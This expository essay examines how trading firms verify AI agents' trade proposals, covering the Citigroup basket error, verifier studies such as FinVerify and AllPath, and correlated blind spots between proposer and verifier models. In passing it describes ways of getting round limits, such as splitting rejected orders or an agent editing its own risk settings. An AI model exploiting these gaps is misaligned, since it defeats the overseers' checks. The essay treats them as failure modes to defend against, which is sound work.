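| Checks for missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | Stopped them |
| Alerts for orders above $25 million | 284 | $189 billion | Informed a monitoring desk |
| Four controls during execution | 242 | $163 billion | Suspended them partway |
| No suspension | 42 | $24.6 billion | Stayed open until the trader cancelled |

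The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes later. The firm lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

The hard limits worked as designed, but Citigroup had set them far too high. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit allowed an order 12,000 times that size. Even in the erroneous basket, the average order was $1.3 billion, which was below the limit. No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled every order. So would a rule against orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, which the London desk applied only to orders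 that bypassed the algorithm.

Most of the other checks only produced warnings. The trader saw a single box with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the remaining warnings with one click. This arrangement lets the person who has just made a mistake decide whether the warning about it is right. The warning limit for the basket's total value was $100 million, less than twice the size of the intended trade, so that warning probably also appeared on legitimate trades.

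A missing data feed disabled two displays that might have revealed the error. One field multiplied the quantity by the index price, which defaulted to −1 without the feed, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. In the warning about the basket's total value, the system reported that it could not find the total because it lacked market data. Several other fields showed the right value, but the trader checked only the field showing −58,000,000. The order was allowed to continue despite the missing price and total, but a check that can't compute its result should stop the order until somebody has found out why.

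People were supposed to catch what the code let through. The staff who monitored such orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them escalated none of the 284 size alerts. Another team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had found the error by looking at the trading desk's overall position, which was falling by hundreds of millions of dollars when it should have been large and positive.

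Within eleven days, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit for baskets and the missing volume rule, and cut the limit per order to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the basket of 2 May. They would probably not stop the same $58 million trade entered with one extra zero, because $580 million is far below $4 billion and the average order would be under $2 million. The desk can't set the basket limit much lower if it also handles legitimate baskets of a billion dollars. As with any verifier, the firm has to trade off false approvals against false rejections, and a hard limit that rarely stops a sound order will catch only gross errors.

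In an earlier loss at the same firm, a limit did stop the order. In May 2018, a desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million maximum. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent one of them in time, but they overlooked the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase of two million shares pushed up the price, and when it fell back the next morning the firm lost $2.7 million. A proposer, whether a person or a language model, can defeat a size limit by splitting a rejected order until each piece passes, which is a reason to apply limits to totals over a period as well as to single orders.

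The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum order value in another system 985 times in about a year without the approval company policy required. A limit is only a warning if a trader can raise it whenever an order exceeds it, and the same would be true for an agent with write access to its own risk settings.

### Checking a figure against the company's own filing

Checking an order against a size limit requires only the order and some market data. Checking the claim behind an order is harder, because the claim is usually a sentence and the evidence may be a 200-page annual report. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for numerical claims made by financial agents. The verifier uses a language model to read the text and code to judge the claim.

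The verifier receives a question, a fixed set of evidence and the agent's answer, with its calculation and citations if there are any. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for Texas Instruments' total current assets in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agent's answer is $8,946 million. A language model first identifies the numbers behind the answer and records the period, unit and company for each, along with an exact quotation from the evidence. Here it finds four items, which add up to 8,946 (3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102).

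Code then searches the evidence for each quotation and discards any that it can't find or that doesn't contain the number. The verifier can't accept a claim that depends on a discarded quotation, so a model can't get a claim accepted by making up a source. A model can still attach the wrong year to a real number, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

Next, fixed rules determine which of five groups of checks, which the paper calls protocols, apply. Guan and colleagues derived the protocols from 190 wrong answers in a public collection of financial agents' work, and sorted each answer by the earliest cause of its error.

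| Protocol | Question for the code | Wrong answers of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Does the evidence contain the number, and does it match the filed figure? | 145 |
| Financial-model fidelity | Does the calculation use the right definition or formula? | 32 |
| Comparability | Do the numbers share a period, unit, company and accounting basis? | 8 |
| Temporal integrity | Was the document public on the date of the decision? | 3 |
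| Accounting integrity | Do the arithmetic and the accounting identities hold? | 2 |

For Texas Instruments, the quotations are real, the year is right and the sum is correct. The accounting check finds the error anyway. US companies file their accounts with the SEC in a machine-readable format, XBRL, and declare which items make up each total. Texas Instruments' declaration includes a fifth item, inventories of 4,804, so the total should be 13,750. If v is the agent's figure and v̂ the one computed from the filing, the code tolerates a difference of up to

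τ = 10⁻⁴ × max(|v̂|, |v|, 1),

which is 1.375 here. The actual difference is 4,804. The code also tries v multiplied and divided by 100, so that 0.12 and 12% count as the same answer.

The verifier accepts the claim if every applicable check passes and rejects it if any check finds a violation. If it finds no violation but can't complete a required check, it *abstains*, meaning that the evidence is too thin to accept or reject the claim. Citigroup's order system could not abstain, and treated a missing price as a number.

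The error counts suggest that a fund should put more effort into checking an agent's evidence than its arithmetic. Recalculating the agent's sums would have addressed 2 of the 190 errors, or about 1%, while 145, or over three quarters, came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. In one case, an agent asked about Walmart read the wrong table and reported that income outside the US had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. A language model labelled each error in a single call, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The gap between 145 and 2 is probably too large for labelling errors to reverse, but I would not rely on the difference between counts of 8 and 3.

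Guan and colleagues compared their verifier with a model judge that read the evidence and accepted or rejected the answer. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The table covers three of their five test sets. The agent answers are the set that the 190 errors came from. The SEC-filed data contains questions about totals in company accounts. Each TAT-QA question comes with only a table and some paragraphs.

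| Test set and verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Abstentions | Approval precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers, FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% |
| Agent answers, model judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% |
| SEC-filed data, FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% |
| SEC-filed data, model judge | 254 | 4 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% |
| TAT-QA, FinVerify | 501 | 43 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% |
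| TAT-QA, model judge | 203 | 15 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% |

On the agent answers, FinVerify made far fewer false approvals than the judge, but it also accepted fewer than half of the correct answers. At cost ratio λ, FinVerify earns 69 − 21λ units and the judge earns 155 − 120λ. FinVerify is therefore better when a false approval costs at least about as much as a correct one gains, but it loses money above a cost ratio of 3.3. At a cost ratio of 20, a fund needs a precision of about 95% to break even, well above FinVerify's 76.7%.

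The 67 abstentions include 33 correct and 34 wrong answers, so an abstention is almost no help in judging whether an answer is right. Those cases need *escalation*, which means passing them to a slower or more expensive examiner, often a person. Here, that would affect nearly one answer in five.

On this set, 65 of FinVerify's 200 rejections were of answers that the dataset labels correct, even though the method is supposed to reject a claim only when code has proved a violation. Some of those labels may be wrong, but it is more likely that the language model often gave the code the wrong material. If the model supplies the wrong year for a number, for example, the code will find a mismatch that doesn't exist, even if the code itself has no errors. For these longer answers, the model also identifies which facts a complete answer needs, and a mistake there can lead to a wrong rejection too.

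The best evidence for fixed rules comes from the SEC-filed data, where FinVerify accepted one wrong answer among 485. With a single error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, but even that would be low enough for a cost ratio of almost 100. The judge's precision was nearly as high, but it rejected 247 correct answers, while FinVerify rejected 17. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the judge was given only an excerpt with the total removed, while FinVerify had access to the full filing. Some of the judge's rejections may have been reasonable on that evidence. A judge with the same filings and a calculator might close much of the gap, but nobody has run that comparison.

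On TAT-QA, FinVerify had no filing to consult, and it accepted 43 wrong answers and rejected only 4. Its precision was 92.1%, barely above the 90.9% that accepting every answer would have given. Code can verify that a number appears in the text and that the arithmetic is right, but apparently most of the remaining errors come from using the wrong number. Most of the method's advantage comes from the company's own filed figures.

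The 76.7% is also likely to be optimistic because Guan and colleagues designed the five protocols after studying the wrong answers in the agent collection, then measured the verifier on the same collection. They did not test the protocols separately, so it is unclear which of them contributed to the result. They present the system as an aid to human reviewers that does not itself approve anything.

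### Code before the model

In FinVerify, a model prepares the input and code decides. A trading system can also have code check a finished proposal before a model does. *AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) tested this sequence on cryptocurrency futures for five days in April 2026, using live prices but placing no actual orders.

The process starts with a statistical trigger. Every minute, the system looks for an asset whose latest price move is at least two standard deviations above its recent average, or at least 0.3%. An analyst model then writes a proposal or decides to wait. If it proposes a trade, four lines of code check that

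- the direction is either long or short,
- the analyst's confidence is at least 0.60,
- the stop-loss price is within 2% of the entry price, and
- the size is at most $500.

The code rejects any proposal that fails one of these checks. Otherwise a second model, the risk manager, evaluates the proposal in context and sets the final size. Running the code first saves a model call whenever it rejects a proposal. The code also takes almost no compute, and no argument by the analyst can change its result.

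Two details weaken the guarantee. The confidence check tests a number that the analyst model itself supplies, so an overconfident analyst passes more easily than a careful one. The size check runs before the risk manager sets the size, and Letteri describes no second check of the final figure. If there is none, the $500 limit applies to the proposal but not to the order. A fund that copies this design should also check the final order against the limits.

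The system ran 157 times. The analyst chose to wait in 13 runs, 5 proposals failed at the risk manager stage, and 139 became simulated trades. The paper gives the rejection rate as 3.2% of all runs, which is 3.5% of the 144 proposals that reached that stage. It counts all five as rejections by code, which implies that the additional call to the risk manager model rejected none of the other 139 proposals, though it may have adjusted their sizes.

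Letteri presents the rejections as a sign of a verifiable safety record, and adds them to the 13 waits as evidence that the agents negotiate rather than pass proposals along. A rejection rate can't carry that weight. In the notation of the resampling example, it is

1 − s = 1 − (pt + (1 − p)f),

which mixes the quality of the proposals with both error rates of the verifier. A rate of 3.5% is what one would see if 96.5% of proposals were good and the verifier never erred. It is also what one would see if half the proposals were good and the verifier rejected 3.5% of them at random. The precision would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

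The code's decisions can be partly checked without statistics. A stop-loss 3% from the entry price breaks a 2% limit, so rejecting it is correct as a matter of compliance, but that doesn't show whether the limit stops bad trades. In a simulation, Letteri could have tracked the rejected proposals as if they had gone ahead, at no risk, and compared their results with those of the approved ones. However, there were only five rejections, far too few to learn much from. The approved trades are not much more informative. Of the 139 trades, 72 made money, which is compatible with chance, and the 139 together lost $15.07 before trading costs.

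### An agent that revises its own rules

A five-day simulation also does not show what happens when an agent changes its trading rules. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 with live prices and a brokerage account that holds no real money. Each of its strategies is a file with a written investment case, a list of rules such as "sell everything below $170", an authorisation level and a status. Code compares the rules with market prices during the day. At night, a language model reviews what happened and may propose changes to the strategies.

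The design assigns each kind of action to a verifier.

| Action | Verifier |
|---|---|
| Order from a rule that the operator has authorised to act alone | Code |
| Any other stock order | Code, then the operator |
| Strategy change from the nightly review, 11–27 August | Code, then the operator |
| Strategy change from the nightly review, 27 August to 2 October | Code |
| Strategy change from the chat assistant | Code, then the operator |
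| Switching a strategy on or off, changing risk limits | The operator |

For orders, the code enforces a maximum value and a maximum number per day. It doesn't apply the value limit to closing an option position, because that could trap the owner in a losing position. For strategy changes, the code checks that the file still matches the version the model worked from, that the version number goes up, and that only the investment case and the rules change. The model can tighten a stop-loss but can't give itself permission to trade alone. If equity falls by more than a set fraction from its peak, automatic changes need approval again. This never happened during the test.

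In the period with human approval, the nightly review proposed six changes. The operator approved four and vetoed two. Both vetoed proposals were to buy chip shares close to the market price after a rally, and both had passed every check in code. The operator thought the rally was part of a cycle and prices would come back down. No rule in the system covered that view, and the paper doesn't establish whether it was right.

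Then the operator let the changes take effect automatically. Over the next five weeks, 56 did, and the code rejected none. This zero is as hard to interpret as AgenticAITA's 3.2%. The system also checks the format of each change when the model proposes it, so few malformed changes would reach the final check. The model also had no tool for changing anything else in the file. The final check may still be worth having, even if no invalid change ever reaches it.

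The automatic changes added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them through the chat assistant, after a median of eight days. The removals may overstate the rate of false approvals because they weren't all separate judgements. In one case, the agent added the same kind of options exit rule to four strategies on one day, and the operator removed all four together. Zhang and Li also note that a removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. The agent modified existing conditions 67 times, and the operator never restored an old value. At the least, many of the added rules were well formed but not ones that the operator, the only person responsible, wanted to keep.

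The incidents are more informative than the counts because it is clearer what went wrong. For several days, all four live strategies were marked "draft". The code monitored only active strategies, so no stop-loss was in force, but every screen looked normal. Another time, the broker's server returned a success code without an order number. The system recorded the orders as submitted and used up five rules that can fire only once, for trades that never existed. The operator found both problems by hand. In each case the code had worked correctly on false information about the account, much as Citigroup's display had correctly multiplied by −1. Code caught or contained some other faults, such as a price feed that returned something other than a number.

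One result favours using computation to review trading rules rather than to approve trades. In the nightly review's first revision, the model flagged a mismatch of units in a strategy for Nvidia shares. A rule required the position's weight to be below 12, meaning 12%, but the system expressed weights as decimals, with 20% written as 0.2, so the cap could never apply. The rule was valid code and passed every automatic check. The operator approved the correction. Checking a rule book for limits that can never apply is slow work for a person and requires no market forecast. A mistaken suggestion does little harm as long as somebody reviews it.

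The evidence comes from one system over seven and a half weeks. Its only operator is also the paper's first author, who relied partly on memory to explain the vetoes. No money was at risk, and a person may approve and veto differently when their savings are in the account. The market also changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't show that either arrangement is safer. Only 12 stock orders went through human approval, too few to support conclusions about approving trades as opposed to approving rules.

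### What fixed rules can settle about an order

Fixed rules can fully settle only one of the three approval questions, whether an order obeys the rules, and only if the rule is exact and its inputs are right. To avoid Citigroup's error, the fund's code should compute a trade's value from the final order, stop if a price is missing, and apply the limit to the total of related orders.

Code can partly settle whether the facts are right. If the proposal cites last year's revenue, the filed accounts contain the number and a check like FinVerify's should be very reliable. The car parts maker's raised forecast is harder to check, because companies usually announce sales forecasts in the text of a press release and the machine-readable accounts don't include them. Code can confirm that the quoted sentence exists and that the document was public at the time. A model or a person still has to determine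 whether the new figure covers the same year and the same business as the old one, and the results on TAT-QA suggest that this step would miss many errors.

Fixed rules can't determine whether a trade is good. A fund could require an expected return of at least 50 basis points after costs, and code would enforce that threshold. But the proposer would supply the expected return, as it does the confidence score in AgenticAITA, and the code would have no filed figure to check it against.

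## Errors that proposer and verifier share

When code can't check a claim against a filed figure, a fund will usually want a second opinion from a language model or a person. That opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the proposer is wrong. Suppose the fund's proposer reads the car parts maker's press release and mistakes a 2028 target for this year's forecast. The verifier might repeat the mistake because it is the same model, or a different model trained on much the same text. It might see only the proposer's summary, which already has the wrong year. Or the fund's prompt to both might state that the company has raised its forecast, so neither is likely to check. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the proposer makes and the verifier misses.

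### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and takes the majority result. The calculated gain in reliability assumes that the programs fail independently, so that if each fails in one case in 1,000, any given pair fails together in one in a million.

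*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million further cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

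When one program failed, another program picked at random failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, which is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%. The second program was therefore a much weaker check than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, but it was still useful, because comparing two programs would have exposed about 98% of the failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped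 to debug.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code's calculations, if the programs had failed independently, there would have been 6 joint failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. Such similar counts in three languages suggest that the agents misread the same part of the specification, although the counts alone can't prove it.

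Programs can look quite different and still fail on the same inputs, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures differences in structure and in failures separately. Similarly, the risk agents in TradingAgents may argue in different words and still overlook the same errors.

### What three checks let through

Suppose a trade goes ahead only if three checks all accept it, and each check passes 10% of bad proposals on average. If the checks err independently, together they let through 0.1³, or 0.1%, of bad proposals.

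In practice, some bad proposals are harder to spot than others. Let α be the chance that a check passes one particular bad proposal. The share of bad proposals that get through k checks is then the average of αᵏ over all bad proposals, written mₖ. This average depends on how much α varies, even if its mean stays at 10%. A convenient way to describe the variation is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its averages are

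mₖ = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the mean is 10%. Most bad proposals then almost never pass, and a few pass nearly every time. Three checks let through

m₃ = 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.022,

or 2.2%, which is 22 times as much as independent checks would. The three factors explain why. The first check passes 10% of bad proposals, but the second passes 40% of those that reach it and the third passes 55%, because the bad proposals still in the running are mostly the ones that are hard to spot.

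A true blind spot is worse when many checks are run. Suppose 2% of bad proposals pass every check, and the rest each have an independent 8.2% chance of passing any given check, so that the average pass rate per check is again 10%. No number of checks can then reduce the share of bad proposals that are approved below 2%.

| Number of checks | Independent | Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 2% always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
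| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The model comes from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026). It assumes that α varies across the proposer's wrong outputs, but that for a given output, all checks have the same α and their verdicts are independent. These assumptions suit repeated calls to one model judge, or several judges with the same blind spots, but a sequence of checks by code, a model and a person would need a separate α for each check. Han acknowledges this and treats the single α as a first approximation.

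The correlation between two verdicts on the same bad proposal is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

The correlation is 0.33 in the Beta example and only 0.18 in the blind-spot example, yet more errors get through ten checks in the second. A low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that more checks will keep helping.

If the checks never reject a good proposal, the approval precision after k checks is p/(p + (1 − p)mₖ), where p is the share of good proposals. In one of Han's examples, half the proposals are good, a single check passes 30% of the bad ones, and ρ is 0.3. If the checks were independent, precision after five of them would be 99.8%, but the model gives 95.3%. A fund with a cost ratio of 100 that assumed independence would expect a profit but make a loss.

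Extra checks also reject good proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 800 were sound, and a check wrongly stopped 5% of them. If such checks make these errors independently, a fourth check stops another 34 sound proposals. With the Beta distribution from above, it stops only 1.6 more of the 200 unsound ones, which saves 32 units at a cost ratio of 20. The fourth check therefore loses 2 units overall, even if it costs nothing to run. Precision can fall too. In another of Han's examples, where good proposals also differ in how easily they pass, it peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these examples show what correlation can do, but its strength in practice has to be measured on real models.

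### Whose errors a verifier accepts

A verifier that misses many errors may share the proposer's errors, or it may readily accept wrong answers from any proposer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations. It tested six small models that can read images on medical questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without the reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

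Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each proposer's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The 71.0% probably doesn't carry over to larger models, since almost half of these small models' verdicts were wrong. But because all six showed the preference, a fund that uses one model as both proposer and verifier should expect some of it.

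A model may also overlook an error because it is part of its own answer, even if it would notice the same error elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

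A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering from errors falls when the errors are in its own answer instead of a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models without extended reasoning. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only 28% in its own answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, the blind spot was 41.4%.

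The 64.5% figure compares two success rates on errors that Tsui inserted. Han, for example, misreads it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made but attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting the proposer's work as someone else's would therefore help a little but leave most of the errors uncaught.

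The part of the gap that comes from habit seems fairly easy to remove. Adding "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found that ordinary training examples contain almost no such corrections, while those written by reasoning models contain many, so current models that reason at length are probably less affected.

### Stronger proposers make less obvious errors

Verifiers can also miss errors that they would not have made themselves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini could judge solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. The solutions came from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times its size. The acceptance rate levelled off among the three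 largest models.

Rajput and colleagues used a proposer and a verifier from different companies and kept the verifier fixed. They conclude that a better proposer makes subtler errors, which are harder for any fixed verifier to catch. The same pattern appears in Iyengar's data, where the verifier is a set of ordinary software tests that share no training data with the proposer.

Upgrading the proposer may therefore prevent fewer losses than expected. Suppose the weak proposer is wrong 50% of the time and the strong one 10% (both numbers are invented). If the verifier passes 12% of the weak proposer's wrong proposals and 55% of the strong one's, as measured, wrong proposals that pass would fall only from 6% to 5.5% of all proposals. Precision would still improve, because the strong proposer also supplies many more good proposals.

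A better verifier made a larger difference. On harder mathematics problems with the same proposer, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, while the stronger gpt-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But gpt-4.1 also rejected 46% of all solutions, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues think this loses the savings, because every rejected case goes to an expensive model. That seems a little harsh, since even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39%.

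For approvals, the more useful figure is precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The reported rates imply a precision of about 96% for gpt-4.1 and at most 79% for gpt-4o-mini. At a cost ratio of 20, the fund needs 95%, which only gpt-4.1 reaches. Even that result is uncertain, because the test contained only 78 wrong solutions. The true rate of false approvals for gpt-4.1 could be as high as 12%, which would lower its precision to about 91%.

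### A verifier from another company

The obvious remedy is to use a verifier from a different model family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much this might help, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
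|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

After adjusting for other features of the models, two models from the same company agreed only 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first collection, and 2.2 points more often in the second. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So if a fund replaces a mediocre outside verifier with an excellent one, the new verifier will make fewer errors, but those errors may overlap more with the proposer's.

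Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on the possible answers and on how tempting the wrong ones are. Tempting wrong answers are still a problem for the fund, though. If the press release puts the 2028 target in its headline and this year's forecast in a footnote, models from several companies may all mistakenly pick the target.

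Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for agreement that results from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases, so they agree a lot even if their errors have nothing in common. The corrected measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

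where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is zero if the models agree no more than independent ones would. By this measure, too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from a range of models. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Because the similarity measure compares models' actual answers, a fund could use it to choose a verifier instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

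A panel of several judges might seem safer than any single one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people. One can express the value of a panel as the number of independent judges that would provide the same information,

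n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is here the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.391, this is 2.18. The formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 in this case, no matter how many similar judges join the panel.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the items included many on which people disagree. Unanimous agreement is still weaker evidence than it appears. A fund would probably do better to use one good judge than nine average ones.

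Correlated judgement also affects false rejections. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors. But if one lender wrongly rejects a borrower, the next lender's model may make the same mistake.

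Errors can also cluster when a single verifier judges several proposals for one case. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small Qwen model answer each of about 25,000 mathematics problems eight times, and checked the answers with fixed rules. The rules' errors on the eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight judgments were equivalent to only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Correlation was near zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote a unit, and high for square roots and intervals, which are harder for a program to interpret. Xin did not separate this effect from the difficulty of the problems. Whatever the cause, a fund that resamples ten versions of a trade shouldn't assume that its verifier's errors on them are independent.

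### Changing what the verifier sees

If the verifier tends to make the same errors as the proposer, the fund can at least hide the proposer's conclusion so that the verifier doesn't simply agree with it. Jin and colleagues tried this by having the models answer the medical questions again without seeing the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

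They also checked whether the verifiers made good use of the evidence, by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same dataset. After the swap, the verifiers repeated about 66% of their false approvals and 70% of their correct ones. A verifier that relied properly on the image would presumably have changed its decision more often, and the image evidently did little to help the verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones.

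Asking the model a narrower question worked better. The model first answers again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies the smallest visible feature that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model, which sees neither answer, then looks at the image and reports only on that feature. A fixed rule determines whether this report supports the original answer, and the approval stands only if it does.

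This withdrew 23.9% of the false approvals and 12.1% of the correct ones. The underlying counts imply that precision rose from about 43% to 46%, which is still far too low for decisions where errors are expensive. Jin and colleagues developed the method into a full procedure, MirageCheck, which reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

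For the car parts maker, a comparable check would be to give a fresh model the press release and ask which year the $4 billion figure refers to. The model wouldn't see the proposed trade or the argument for it, and code would compare its answer with the year in the proposal. This keeps the wrong premise out of the prompt and gives the model a smaller task than judging the whole trade. None of these studies tested such a check on trading proposals.

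Giving the verifier different information can also expose errors in the material that the proposer worked from. The closest evidence is that FinVerify made far fewer false approvals when it could consult company filings, although that test also used different questions. The fund's verifier should therefore fetch the press release itself. If it relies on the same analyst agent's summary as the proposer, any mistake in that summary will affect both models, however different they are.

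Of the available verifiers, fixed-rule checks differ most from a language-model proposer. Code that compares two years doesn't interpret text, so it can't misread a press release as a language model can. It will still pass a bad order if its input data contains someone else's error, as happened with Citigroup's missing price. Xin's results show that its errors can also cluster on cases of a certain form, so a second program that interprets the data the same way may add nothing.

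Seeded errors are known mistakes that the fund plants among real proposals. They can reveal a verifier that has stopped paying attention, such as a reviewer who clicks "OK" on everything, but they don't remove a blind spot that the proposer and verifier share. None of these studies tested them as a remedy in live approvals. They also tend to make the verifier look more reliable than it is, because whoever plants the errors will probably choose different ones from those the proposer makes.

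The medical results suggest how large this bias could be if one model serves as both proposer and verifier. If the model passes 5% of errors from other sources, and its odds of passing its own errors are 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, it would pass 11% to 31% of its own. These ratios come from small models and medical images, so they are at best a rough guide to trading. Tests with seeded errors can show that a verifier needs fixing, but they can't establish its false-approval rate.

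### Measuring the false-approval rate

A fund can't learn this rate from its approval system's own reports either. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a proposer on corrected versions of the solutions that its verifier had rejected. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% when measured by the verifier's verdicts, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the correct answers. This was a single training run, so another run might produce different error rates, but errors that the verifier accepts don't appear in any statistic that relies on its verdicts.

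The fund therefore needs proposals from its own proposer, produced under normal conditions, and labels from outside the system. Someone who has seen neither the verdict nor the proposer's argument should open the press release and establish whether the claim is right. The fund then runs the verifier on the wrong proposals and counts how many pass. If none of n wrong proposals passes, the highest false-approval rate f still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

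(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly f = 3/n. With 300 wrong proposals, the rate is therefore below about 1%. If one proposal in five is wrong, the fund has to label about 1,500 to find that many.

Whether a false-approval rate f of 1% is low enough depends on the cost ratio λ. Suppose 80% of proposals are good and the verifier passes 95% of those. The fund breaks even at f = 3.8/λ, which is 19% when λ is 20 and 0.38% when λ is 1,000. To show that f is below 0.38%, the fund would need to test the verifier on almost 800 wrong proposals without a single false approval.

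The wrong proposals must also be reasonably independent. If 300 of them come from 30 misread press releases, and the verifier treats all proposals based on the same release alike, the test contains only 30 separate cases and the bound is about 10%.

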